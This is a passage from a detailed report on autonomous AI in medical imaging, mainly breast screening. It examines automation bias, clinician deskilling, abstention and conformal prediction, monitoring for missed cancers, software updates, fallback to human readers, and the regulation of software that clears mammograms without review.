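|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) he had expected wrong suggestions to mislead inexperienced readers but was surprised that they also misled highly experienced ones (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

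The table probably overstates the harm in normal practice. It compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, adds that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings.

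*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided reading with reading assisted by a real program, made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again with the program six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. Median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it, which means the typical reader found about ten alone but only five or six with the program. Eye tracking showed that readers also searched these images slightly less actively when they used the program.

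False alarms from the program did not have the same effect. On 14 cases without cancer that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They seem to have taken a missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer, while remaining sceptical of the marks they saw. This matters for screening because reviewers most need to find the cancers the software fails to mark. However, the readers always read the cases without the software first, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that they had little experience with such software.

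A randomised trial suggests that wrong advice does less damage when it is rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a program called PulmoFoundation, and the group that used it first was chosen at random. The program was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses made with its help. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those they were also wrong without the program. In the other 12, a tenth of the program's errors, they were right without it, so following it led them to a wrong diagnosis. That share is much smaller than in either mammography experiment.

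In a 2025 study of radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about three quarters of the time. Students had a larger drop of 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

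Training may not prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases with a language model. The group that received advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the other group. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

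Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the software, have shown mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms after researchers had secretly altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed 36% of the altered ratings without a heatmap and 18% with one. But they were reading the images for the third time in the heatmap session, so practice may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an older study in which explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI was biased.

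Filippo Pesapane, who led the heatmap experiment, advises radiologists to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). His own results support this only weakly. When the radiologists read the image first, they still changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 34% of the altered cases.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert.

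### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use software every day may get worse at working without it. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without this software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

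The study was observational, so the fall may have another cause. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. The time of year or some other change at the centres could also have affected the results. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence that AI reduces unaided performance.

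Even if loss of skill caused the whole fall, patients might still be better off overall. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A clinic that always used the software could detect adenomas in a larger share of patients than before, and in a smaller share only when the software was unavailable.

Loss of unaided skill is a serious problem for any plan to fall back on humans. Suppose a screening programme uses software to clear 60% of mammograms and employs only enough radiologists to read the rest. If a faulty update forces the programme to switch the software off, the radiologists will have two and a half times as many examinations to read. If their unaided skill has also declined, they will miss more cancers, with no software to detect the ones they miss.

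Radiologists in such a programme might lose more skill than the Polish doctors, who still performed colonoscopies themselves. They would rarely see a clearly normal mammogram, so they might forget how varied normal breasts look and recall too many healthy women. But they would also see cancer more often, which could make them better at recognising it.

Future radiologists may never learn to read images without AI. One of the radiologists Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed compared training with AI to learning to drive only automatic cars. A programme could require its staff to read some images unaided, but that would take some of the time the software was meant to save.

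### Clinician, software or both

Many studies show that clinicians read scans more accurately with software than without it. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which clinicians read the same kinds of scans with and without software. In the 23 studies whose results they could combine, software raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. They had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies. On average, about half of the patients in the tests had cancer, far more than in screening. In a smaller mammography study, 12 radiologists read 150 examinations and detected cancer more accurately with AI, and there was no evidence that they took longer (RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*).

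These results support giving clinicians software, but deciding whether to remove the clinician requires comparing clinicians who use the software with the software alone. Rahmim and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

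The lung pathology trial supports the same conclusion. Calculated from its counts, the program was right in 97.7% of diagnoses, pathologists using it in 91.3%, and pathologists without it in 82.8%. The program helped pathologists considerably, but it would have done better alone. Pathologists using it corrected at most 27 of its 120 mistakes, and they gave a wrong diagnosis at least 340 times when it had shown them the right one. The program might do worse on tissue from other hospitals, where a pathologist's review could be more useful.

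Agarwal and colleagues tried to work out why pairs do badly. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of their radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers described how a radiologist combines the two opinions with a formula, which in simplified form is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

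An ideal reasoner would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only the evidence the AI added to her own. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. By itself, this error would make the AI less helpful but not harmful.

Their other error was to treat the AI's output as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow makes a radiologist think there is a 50% chance of pneumonia. The software then flags the image, and she knows that it flags pneumonia nine times as often as healthy lungs. If the flag were independent evidence, her estimate should rise to 90%. But if the software only reacted to the same shadow, her estimate should stay at 50%. Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate with software than without it.

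In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it otherwise. Accuracy also improved when the radiologists themselves were uncertain, but fell when they were confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to software alone. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the study used the averaged opinion of five specialists as the correct answer. A radiologist who saw something the specialists missed would therefore have been scored as less accurate.

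These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while many of those in the Dratsch experiment followed it even when it was wrong. The findings are compatible because knowing when to override software is a different skill from trusting it more or less overall. The pathologists made both mistakes. They sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis to follow the program, but much more often they failed to follow it when it was right.

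Even a clinician who always knew when to override the software could add little if both made the same mistakes. In the pathology trial, when pathologists and the program gave the same wrong answer, the pathologists had mostly given that answer without the program too. By contrast, in the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, the radiologist and Google's system complemented each other.

Review also takes time, even when it adds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists took about as long with AI as without it. In the British experiment, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the software made no marks and 34 seconds when it made four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The large time saving in MASAI came from dropping one of the two human readings for most women. A hospital where only one radiologist reads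 each mammogram can't save time this way unless it lets software clear some mammograms without a radiologist.

### The Johns Hopkins study

Allegretto, in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, reports that radiologists at Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore found slightly more cancers and recalled slightly more women after the AI system Transpara was introduced, but both differences could be due to chance. Researchers led by Emily Ambinder compared 21,630 examinations from 2022 and 2023, before the introduction, with 24,520 from 2024 and 2025. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women before and 7.0 after, and they recalled 12.3% of women before and 12.8% after. American hospitals might be expected to gain more from AI than European programmes with double reading, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

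The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because on these counts the true change in detection could range from about a fifth fewer cancers to a quarter more. Staff and patients may also have changed between the two periods. But Pesapane warns that American hospitals widely adopted an older kind of software, computer-aided detection, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

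In the Johns Hopkins results, radiologists found 171 cancers after Transpara was introduced, including 15 that it missed. Eight of the 15 were in examinations it had rated low-risk. The other seven were in examinations it had rated intermediate-risk, but it had not marked the cancers. The 171 exclude cancers that the radiologists missed, so they can't show how many of those Transpara could have found.

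About 15,000 examinations were rated low-risk. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of the women in this group, or nearly 1,300, to find the eight cancers, which is about 160 recalls per cancer. Letting the software clear these examinations on its own would have avoided about 40% of all recalls and missed about 5% of the detected cancers.

### The radiology societies and their critics

In 2020, the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA to wait before creating a regulatory path for autonomous AI in radiology (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that such programs would work at different hospitals, or a way to ensure that they kept working over time. They also wanted hospitals to gain more experience with supervised AI first, and considered the level of safety needed to replace physicians "a long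 way off".

The societies did support one kind of autonomous software, which would look for conditions such as emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis on scans ordered for other reasons and send the results to the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings get overlooked in their reports. Such software would help patients without replacing radiologists, whose interests the societies represent.

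Their concern about differences between hospitals looks justified, given the software upgrade in Aberdeen and the low scores on Philips machines in Switzerland. Their view that safe autonomy was far away is harder to defend for clearing normal mammograms after the PRAIM and AITIC results. It is still reasonable for treatment, which neither study tested.

In interviews by Chupetlovska and colleagues, 15 of 18 radiologists wanted to retain human oversight. Seven worried about automation bias and dependence on AI, and only four mentioned job losses as a concern. The sample is small and comes from two university hospitals, but all 18 had used AI in clinical work or research.

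Critics reply that a doctor's signature can reassure patients without making them safer. If a radiologist spent nine seconds on each mammogram the software had cleared, the hospital could truthfully tell every woman that a doctor had reviewed her images, but the doctor would probably miss most of what the software missed. Gitau supports human oversight but warns that clinicians who hand routine work to AI may gradually become less able to check it (*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, 2026). Five radiology societies, including the two that wrote to the FDA, accept in a 2024 joint statement that automation bias can weaken oversight (*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*).

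This is a good argument against counting a signature as a safeguard, but not for removing the reviewer. Gitau would rather make review more active, for instance by showing how confident the software is and making it easy to disagree with. A hospital could also test its reviewers by mixing scans with known cancers into those the software has cleared and counting how many of the cancers the reviewers find.

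Even a biased reviewer can be useful. The British readers still found 39% of the cancers the software had missed, though they may have been more alert in a test than at work. Whether that justifies reviewing every case depends on how often the software makes a serious mistake. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists read almost 1,900 low-risk mammograms for each cancer they found. If software chose patients for surgery and one in ten didn't need it, a doctor who caught 39% of those mistakes would prevent one needless operation for about every 26 patients she reviewed.

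## Abstention, monitoring and automatic return to human reading

Software that works without a reviewer needs other protection against its mistakes. It can pass difficult cases to a clinician, which is called abstention. The programme can also monitor the software's results and return all reading to humans if those results get worse. Both safeguards catch large, obvious faults well, but a modest rise in missed cancers could go undetected for years.

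### Refusing a case

The first checks happen before the software scores an image. IDx-DR, for instance, rejects blurred or badly framed photographs. A program can also read the details stored with an image and reject images of patients or from machines outside its approved use.

When software declines to assess a scan, this helps only if somebody takes over the case. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses software to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The software does not assess children, so a child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours in the ordinary queue. The radiographer notices the bleeding but assumes the software will flag it. The hospital solves the problem by moving every child's head scan to the top of the list.

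A program can also look for unfamiliar images. One common method turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of the training images. This would catch a picture of the wrong body part, but it could easily miss a rare tumour on an otherwise ordinary mammogram, because the image may resemble thousands of healthy ones.

The software can refuse cases in which its confidence is below a threshold. Its performance is then described by its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. Suppose the software gets 50 cases wrong when it decides all of 1,000. If it decides only the 800 it is most confident about and gets 8 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its error rate is 1%. The other 42 errors were among the 200 refused cases, so patients benefit only if clinicians do better on those. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of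 Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) recommends plotting error rate against coverage, because software can achieve a very low error rate by deciding very few cases.

In autonomous triage, coverage is the share of women the software clears, and the error that matters is a cancer among them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A program may be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar cases, as might happen with mammograms of women with breast implants. More training images would reduce this uncertainty, and a radiologist who has read many such mammograms can help straight away.

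In other cases the image doesn't contain the answer. If dense tissue could be hiding a tumour, more training won't help the system see it, and a radiologist looking at the same image may be equally unsure. An ultrasound scan would be more useful than a second opinion. A system that sends every uncertain case to a human reader would therefore waste some of the reader's time.

The prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues made a similar distinction. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, they preferred a summary of the options. When the software lacked data on similar patients, more of them wanted it to give no recommendation, which would also protect them from automation bias. But a neural network can give a high confidence score to an image unlike anything in its training data, so low confidence alone is a poor test for whether the software lacks relevant data.

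LaRocco and colleagues argue that a system which abstains properly and explains itself is closer to supervised decision support than to an autonomous agent, but that depends on how often it abstains. A program that clears more than half of all mammograms without a human reader still makes many decisions alone.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a model's scores into answers with a statistical guarantee. For a 90% guarantee, it works as follows:

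1. The developer sets aside some examinations with known results that the model did not see in training.
2. For each one, the developer calculates how badly the model's score fits the true answer. If the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.7, the misfit is 0.3.
3. The developer finds the misfit that about 90% of these examinations do not exceed.
4. For a new patient, the program lists every answer whose misfit is no larger than that value.

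*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that produces a list of possible answers for each patient. If the options are "healthy" and "cancer", the list can contain either one, both or neither. A patient goes home without review only if the list contains just the low-risk answer. Clinicians see everyone else.

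If new patients come from the same mix as those used to set the limit, the method guarantees that the list will contain the true answer for at least 90% of them on average, however the model works. Researchers call this percentage "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of cases decided.

For screening, an average is nearly worthless. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a program that answered "healthy" every time would be right for 99.4% of them. It would satisfy a 99% guarantee and miss every cancer. Li and colleagues give the general rule. If a share π of patients have the disease and the method allows an error rate of α, the share of sick patients whose list includes the disease is at least

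1 − α/π, or zero if this is negative

In a study of lung cancer patients, 22.8% had the outcome the model was meant to predict. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the guarantee covered only 56% of them. Adjusting the scores for the lower rate of this outcome in the new group reduced the number of patients who needed review, but some of those released without review went on to have the outcome.

A developer can instead set a separate limit using only patients with the disease. This gives the right guarantee but requires many cases. An allowed error rate of 10% requires at least nine cancers, and a rate of 1% requires at least 99, which takes about 16,500 screening examinations to find. With exactly 99 cancers, the software could clear only women who scored lower than all of them, and with fewer it could not clear anyone at the 1% rate. Li and colleagues had so few cases that this method sent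 nearly all patients back to clinicians, which is safe but saves almost no work.

The guarantee also does not apply to each group of patients separately. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on seven kinds of skin lesion. The method met its overall target, but the list included the true answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

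The guarantee also does not apply to the definite answers, which are the ones an autonomous system would act on. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a program could meet a 90% target by listing both answers for 90% of patients and giving the other 10% a single, wrong answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports a milder case. The program came close to its 90% target, but it listed both outcomes for 72.7% of cases. Those cases could not count as errors, so all the errors were among the remaining 27.3%, and more than a third of the definite answers were wrong.

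The guarantee can fail in a new population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), kidney disease models produced lists that contained the true answer for only 22% to 25% of patients in a new population, against a target of 90%. The paper recommends watching for such a fall as an immediate warning. In screening, the warning would be delayed, because calculating the figure requires knowing which of the cleared women had cancer.

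Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee for tissue images from new hospitals by recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images. In breast screening, 1,000 examinations would contain about six cancers. Related methods directly limit a chosen error, such as the share of a tumour that an automatic outline misses. Such guarantees also need new data or reweighting when conditions change, according to *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026).

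### Vara's monitoring system

Abstention depends on scores that can drift, so a programme also has to monitor the whole system. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

Vara's certified product includes a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to Vara's press release, ATMON sets an operating point for each site to keep differences between mammography machines from changing how many women the software clears. It tracks that operating point, changes in the machines, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals. According to a longer Vara post, it also tracks the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

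This is a sensible list, but everything known about how well ATMON works comes from Vara. The company claims it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019, and that this experience made the certificate possible. Vara (2025) also claims regulators saw its monitoring as "setting a new standard". Its announcements do not give the limits, the usual delay before an alarm, the number of false alarms or any case of a site switching back. MedTech Dive repeats the company's description and notes that Vara funded PRAIM.

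Vara could answer much of this by running ATMON on stored mammograms from sites that upgraded their machines. It could then publish how many days passed before each alarm and how often an alarm sounded when nothing had changed.

### Why extra misses go unnoticed

The most important failure, a rise in missed cancers, is also the hardest to detect. At a site with 20,000 examinations a year, software that clears 56.7% of them would give 11,340 women a year an all-clear that no radiologist has checked. At PRAIM's rate of 45 cancers in 262,055 cleared examinations, about two of these women would have a cancer that radiologists would have found.

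A fault that doubled the number of misses to about four a year would be hard to detect quickly, because the site would see four or more in 13% of normal years anyway. Setting a higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay detection of the fault.

| Misses in a year that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal year | Chance of an alarm in a year when the miss rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
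| 4 or more | 13% | 55% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 35% |
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 20% |

With a limit of six, the site would wait five years on average for the alarm.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that the site can count the misses. Once radiologists stop reading the cleared images, the missed cancers will appear only later, mixed in with interval cancers that human readers would also have missed. In the Norwegian data from Bergan and colleagues, a cut-off that cleared a similar share of women left about 8 interval cancers per 10,000 cleared women. At that rate, the site would have nine interval cancers among its cleared women before counting any additional misses. Two additional misses would bring the total to 11 and a doubled miss rate would bring it to 13, but chance alone moves a count of 11 by about three either way.

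The cancer detection rate would not reveal the fault any better, because the site would normally find about 124 cancers a year, give or take 11, and the fault would reduce that by two.

Even a well-run site may therefore be unable to tell that its software misses twice as many cancers as before. Some programmes might accept that if it affects two women a year in 11,340, but the same calculation means that nobody could confirm from one site's results that the true number is still two.

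### Reading a random sample

One remedy is to have radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared examinations. At this site that would be 567 examinations a year, which would take two radiologists about 12 hours in total at the reading times measured in PRAIM.

Such a sample would contain a missed cancer about once every ten years, or every five if the miss rate doubled. If the radiologists found no cancer in 567 examinations, the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 53 per 10,000, at 95% confidence. The cancer rate among all the women in PRAIM, including those with suspicious mammograms, was 62 per 10,000. A year's audit with no cancers could therefore barely distinguish good software from a program that cleared women at random.

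Radiologists disagree with the software much more often than they find cancers, so a change in the number of disagreements can be detected sooner. Eisemann and colleagues report that 13,486 of the examinations tagged as normal went to a consensus conference, which the German programme holds when at least one reader finds something suspicious. At that rate, the sample would contain about 29 such cases a year, and a rise to 58 would be noticeable. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the rate at which radiologists disagree with software for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring.

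But the number of disagreements is not a reliable measure of how many cancers the software misses. Only one in 300 of the consensus cases in PRAIM turned out to be cancer, so disagreements could double without the software getting worse, perhaps because a cautious new radiologist had joined. The software could also begin to miss faint tumours without causing more disagreements, if the radiologists reading the sample overlook them too.

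The sample would be better at exposing practical faults, such as images with part of the breast missing or a machine whose pictures have changed. A programme could also read more of the examinations just below the cut-off, where missed cancers are probably more common. This would find more missed cancers for the same effort, but it would not catch a tumour that the software had given a very low score.

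### Faster signals and their blind spots

A programme can monitor some signals without knowing which patients have cancer. The site handles about 80 examinations on a working day and normally clears about 45. If an upgrade cut the number cleared to 32, the change would be apparent within days, and the distribution of scores would also shift. To detect smaller changes, a programme can use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up each day's departure from the expected figure after subtracting an allowance for chance. A small shift that lasts for weeks eventually pushes the total past a limit, even if no single day looks unusual.

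*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* describes a system that compares several kinds of data to detect changes in real time. Kundu (2025) found that a mammography model performed notably worse in certain groups of women and adopted a method that issues an alert when performance drifts. Monitoring each group separately can expose a fault that the overall average hides, but each group has fewer cases, so alarms will be slower or less reliable.

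The main weakness of these signals is that cancers make up less than 1% of examinations, so if the software began giving low scores to one type of tumour, the share of women cleared would hardly change. The signals can also change for harmless reasons. If a programme starts inviting younger women, its scores will differ, and an alarm then means only that someone should check whether the old cut-off still suits the women being screened.

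Automatic adjustment can also hide a fault. If a monitoring system keeps moving the cut-off so that the site always clears 57% of women, the share cleared will look normal whatever happens to the scores. Vara has not published how ATMON sets each site's operating point, so it is unclear whether ATMON has this problem. A good design would record every adjustment and raise an alarm when one is large.

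A change in a mammography machine's software may be the simplest and most useful early signal. Machines usually record their model and software version with each image, so a monitoring program can detect an upgrade from the first mammogram taken after it. The site could then stop clearing examinations until someone has checked the new images, without waiting for errors to appear in the results.

### Pooling sites and linking registries

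A company that monitors many sites can detect a fault they share, such as a faulty model update, much faster than a single site could. If Vara's software handled its claimed 250,000 German screenings a month at PRAIM's rates, it would miss about 24 cancers a month, and a rise to 48 would soon be obvious once the diagnoses were known. Pooling fails to detect a problem with one hospital's machine, because doubling the miss rate at just one site would raise the national total only from about 292 a year to 294. Grouping the sites by machine model and software version is a reasonable compromise.

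Monitoring a large number of examinations does not guarantee a clear answer. In *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice*, Byng, Bunk and colleagues (2022) reported on nine months of Vara's live monitoring at six German screening units. From about 60,000 examinations, they estimated that the odds of detecting cancer were 11% higher with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 31% higher. They called this a trend towards higher detection, but the result does not establish that detection was higher.

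To count missed cancers, a programme has to compare its list of cleared women with a cancer registry. When the registry records a new breast cancer in a cleared woman, radiologists can look at her old mammogram and judge whether the tumour was visible. In the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the studies that included interval cancers followed women for 12 or 24 months after screening.

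Even for cancers found at screening, final documentation of the diagnosis can take several months, so Eisemann and colleagues waited at least 200 days after each examination. Daily monitoring therefore cannot include an up-to-date cancer detection rate.

European rules require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but DI Europe's *AI after deployment* reports that manufacturers depend on hospitals for feedback and data on patient outcomes. Before a programme starts clearing mammograms automatically, it should arrange the link to its registry, or it may find after two years that it cannot match the records.

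### Updating the software

A software update can make earlier evidence out of date. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the AI models. The 45 misses therefore come from several models and are too few to show whether one model was worse than another. The version certified in 2026 is presumably newer than any used in PRAIM.

Software updates can change results a great deal. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that compared two versions of a program for counting and measuring lung nodules, before and after an update, on the same CT scans. The versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up decisions.

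The same kind of comparison can test a mammography update before any patient depends on it. The developer runs both versions on stored examinations with known outcomes, including interval cancers, and checks which cancers each version would clear. This reveals far more about misses than trying the update at one site for a year. The developer must keep the test images out of training. In PRAIM, for example, none of the model updates used data from the study. A quick daily test on a fixed set of images can also confirm that nobody has changed the software by accident, but it cannot detect a change in the images arriving from the clinic.

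A machine upgrade is harder to handle because there are no old images from the upgraded machine. A site can reset the cut-off with 1,000 new mammograms, which is enough to bring the share of women cleared to within about three percentage points of the target. But those 1,000 would include only about six cancers, so the site would be assuming that the software still ranks tumours above healthy tissue as well as it did before. Radiologists could keep reading the examinations that the software would have cleared until enough cancers have accumulated across sites with the same upgrade.

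A programme that clears women automatically should also store the software version and cut-off with every result, so that it can find the women affected if a version turns out to be faulty. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, British rules have required hospitals since October 2024 to list the software that helps interpret X-ray images, with its current version and the year they installed it. That list covers the whole department and doesn't record which version cleared each woman.

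### Who reads when the software stops

A switch back to human reading works only if there are humans to do it. PRAIM's reading times suggest how many hours the example site would need:

| | Examinations read by two radiologists | Reading time a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software clears 56.7% | 8,660 | 322 hours |
| Full double reading | 20,000 | 568 hours |

The difference is 246 hours a year, or less than five hours a week. That is an underestimate, because the readers in PRAIM could see which examinations the software had tagged as normal and would probably read more slowly without the tags. More women would also need a consensus conference or further tests. Still, one site could probably manage for a while with overtime or help from a neighbouring one.

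Returning to human reading would be much harder if a faulty update stopped the software everywhere. For 250,000 examinations a month, the extra reading would take about 700 hours a week, and no neighbouring site would have radiologists to spare. A national programme therefore needs a reserve of radiologists who normally do other work, such as seeing women with symptoms, but who read enough screening mammograms to stay in practice. The programme can also delay its letters for a week or two while it finds readers. This would do little harm, and without the extra time a programme under pressure might be tempted to keep the software running or set its alarm limits too wide.

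Vara's announcements describe returning a site to full reading, but not what happens to women who received an all-clear before the alarm. If the fault began a month before the alarm, two radiologists could reread all 945 cleared examinations at the example site in about 20 hours of combined reading time. If it began two years before, rereading would take nearly 500 hours, and some of the women would already have had a diagnosis.

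Regular drills would show whether the reserve is large enough. Feng, Phillips and colleagues have proposed that hospitals create units to monitor and maintain their algorithms. Such a unit could switch off automatic clearing on one unannounced day each month, and radiologists would read every mammogram from that day without knowing which ones the software would have cleared. Twelve days a year would cover about 5% of the cleared examinations, so these readings could also serve as the audit sample.

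## Authorisation, liability and the patient's means of redress

Vara's certificate lets the company sell software that clears mammograms without clinician review. A screening programme also needs permission to rely on the software, and a woman whose cancer the software misses needs someone she can hold responsible. Separate laws cover sale, use and liability, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to software that decides by itself.

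### Permission to sell and permission to use

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image to diagnose or treat disease counts as a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. A 2016 law exempts other decision-support software if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It does not analyse an image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
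- It works with medical information such as a diagnosis or a single blood pressure reading.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It shows her the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The guidance relaxes the third condition slightly by allowing a program to recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. A program could therefore use the diagnosis, age and other illnesses of someone with cognitive impairment to draft a treatment plan for a doctor to finalise. If it also analysed a brain scan, it would still count as a device.

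A developer could not avoid regulatory review of an autonomous system by splitting it into an authorised program that reads the mammogram and a second program that chooses the next step from the written result. The guidance exempts a program that uses family history, earlier mammogram results and a gene test to suggest extra scans, but only if it makes those suggestions to a clinician. Software that advises patients directly is a device, so the second program would lose its exemption once it began to act alone.

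The guidance is not binding, and there is now less official advice on how to test such software. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance that the agency reissued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

A hospital that wanted software to close mammography cases would need more than FDA authorisation. LaRocco and colleagues point out that the agency regulates devices but not the practice of medicine. Federal mammography rules also require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images. Changing those rules is presumably part of the "regulatory challenge" that Mitchell Katz mentioned.

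In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk, and private companies called notified bodies assess the riskier ones. Software that informs diagnosis belongs to Class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and to Class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Vara's software is in Class IIb, though one could argue for Class III because a missed cancer can kill.

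A separate rule puts treatment devices in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. The rule's examples are defibrillators and closed-loop systems. A machine that read a scan and then delivered radiotherapy by itself would presumably also be in Class III. The rule might not cover software that only prescribed a drug, because it applies to devices that give treatment themselves.

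British law currently forbids the use that Vara's certificate covers. After every medical X-ray, someone must interpret the result and its implications, a step called clinical evaluation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) explains that this person must be a trained operator authorised by the employer. It quotes government guidance that software "may be used to support clinical evaluation but cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* also states that only qualified humans can be responsible for this step.

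The college adds that an X-ray is not justified unless someone evaluates it clinically. So if only software read a mammogram, the woman should not have been exposed to the radiation. Because these are radiation rules, they don't apply to retinal photographs, ultrasound or MRI. Software alone could clear a retinal photograph without breaking them, although a patient who is wrongly cleared can lose her sight.

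### Whether monitoring counts as human oversight

The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices such as Vara's as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Vara presents its monitoring system, ATMON, as providing this oversight.

The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in regulated products. The Next Web therefore calls Vara "early rather than compliant". Machinery makers won an exemption from direct application of the AI Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* said medical devices were expected to remain under both the Act and medical device law.

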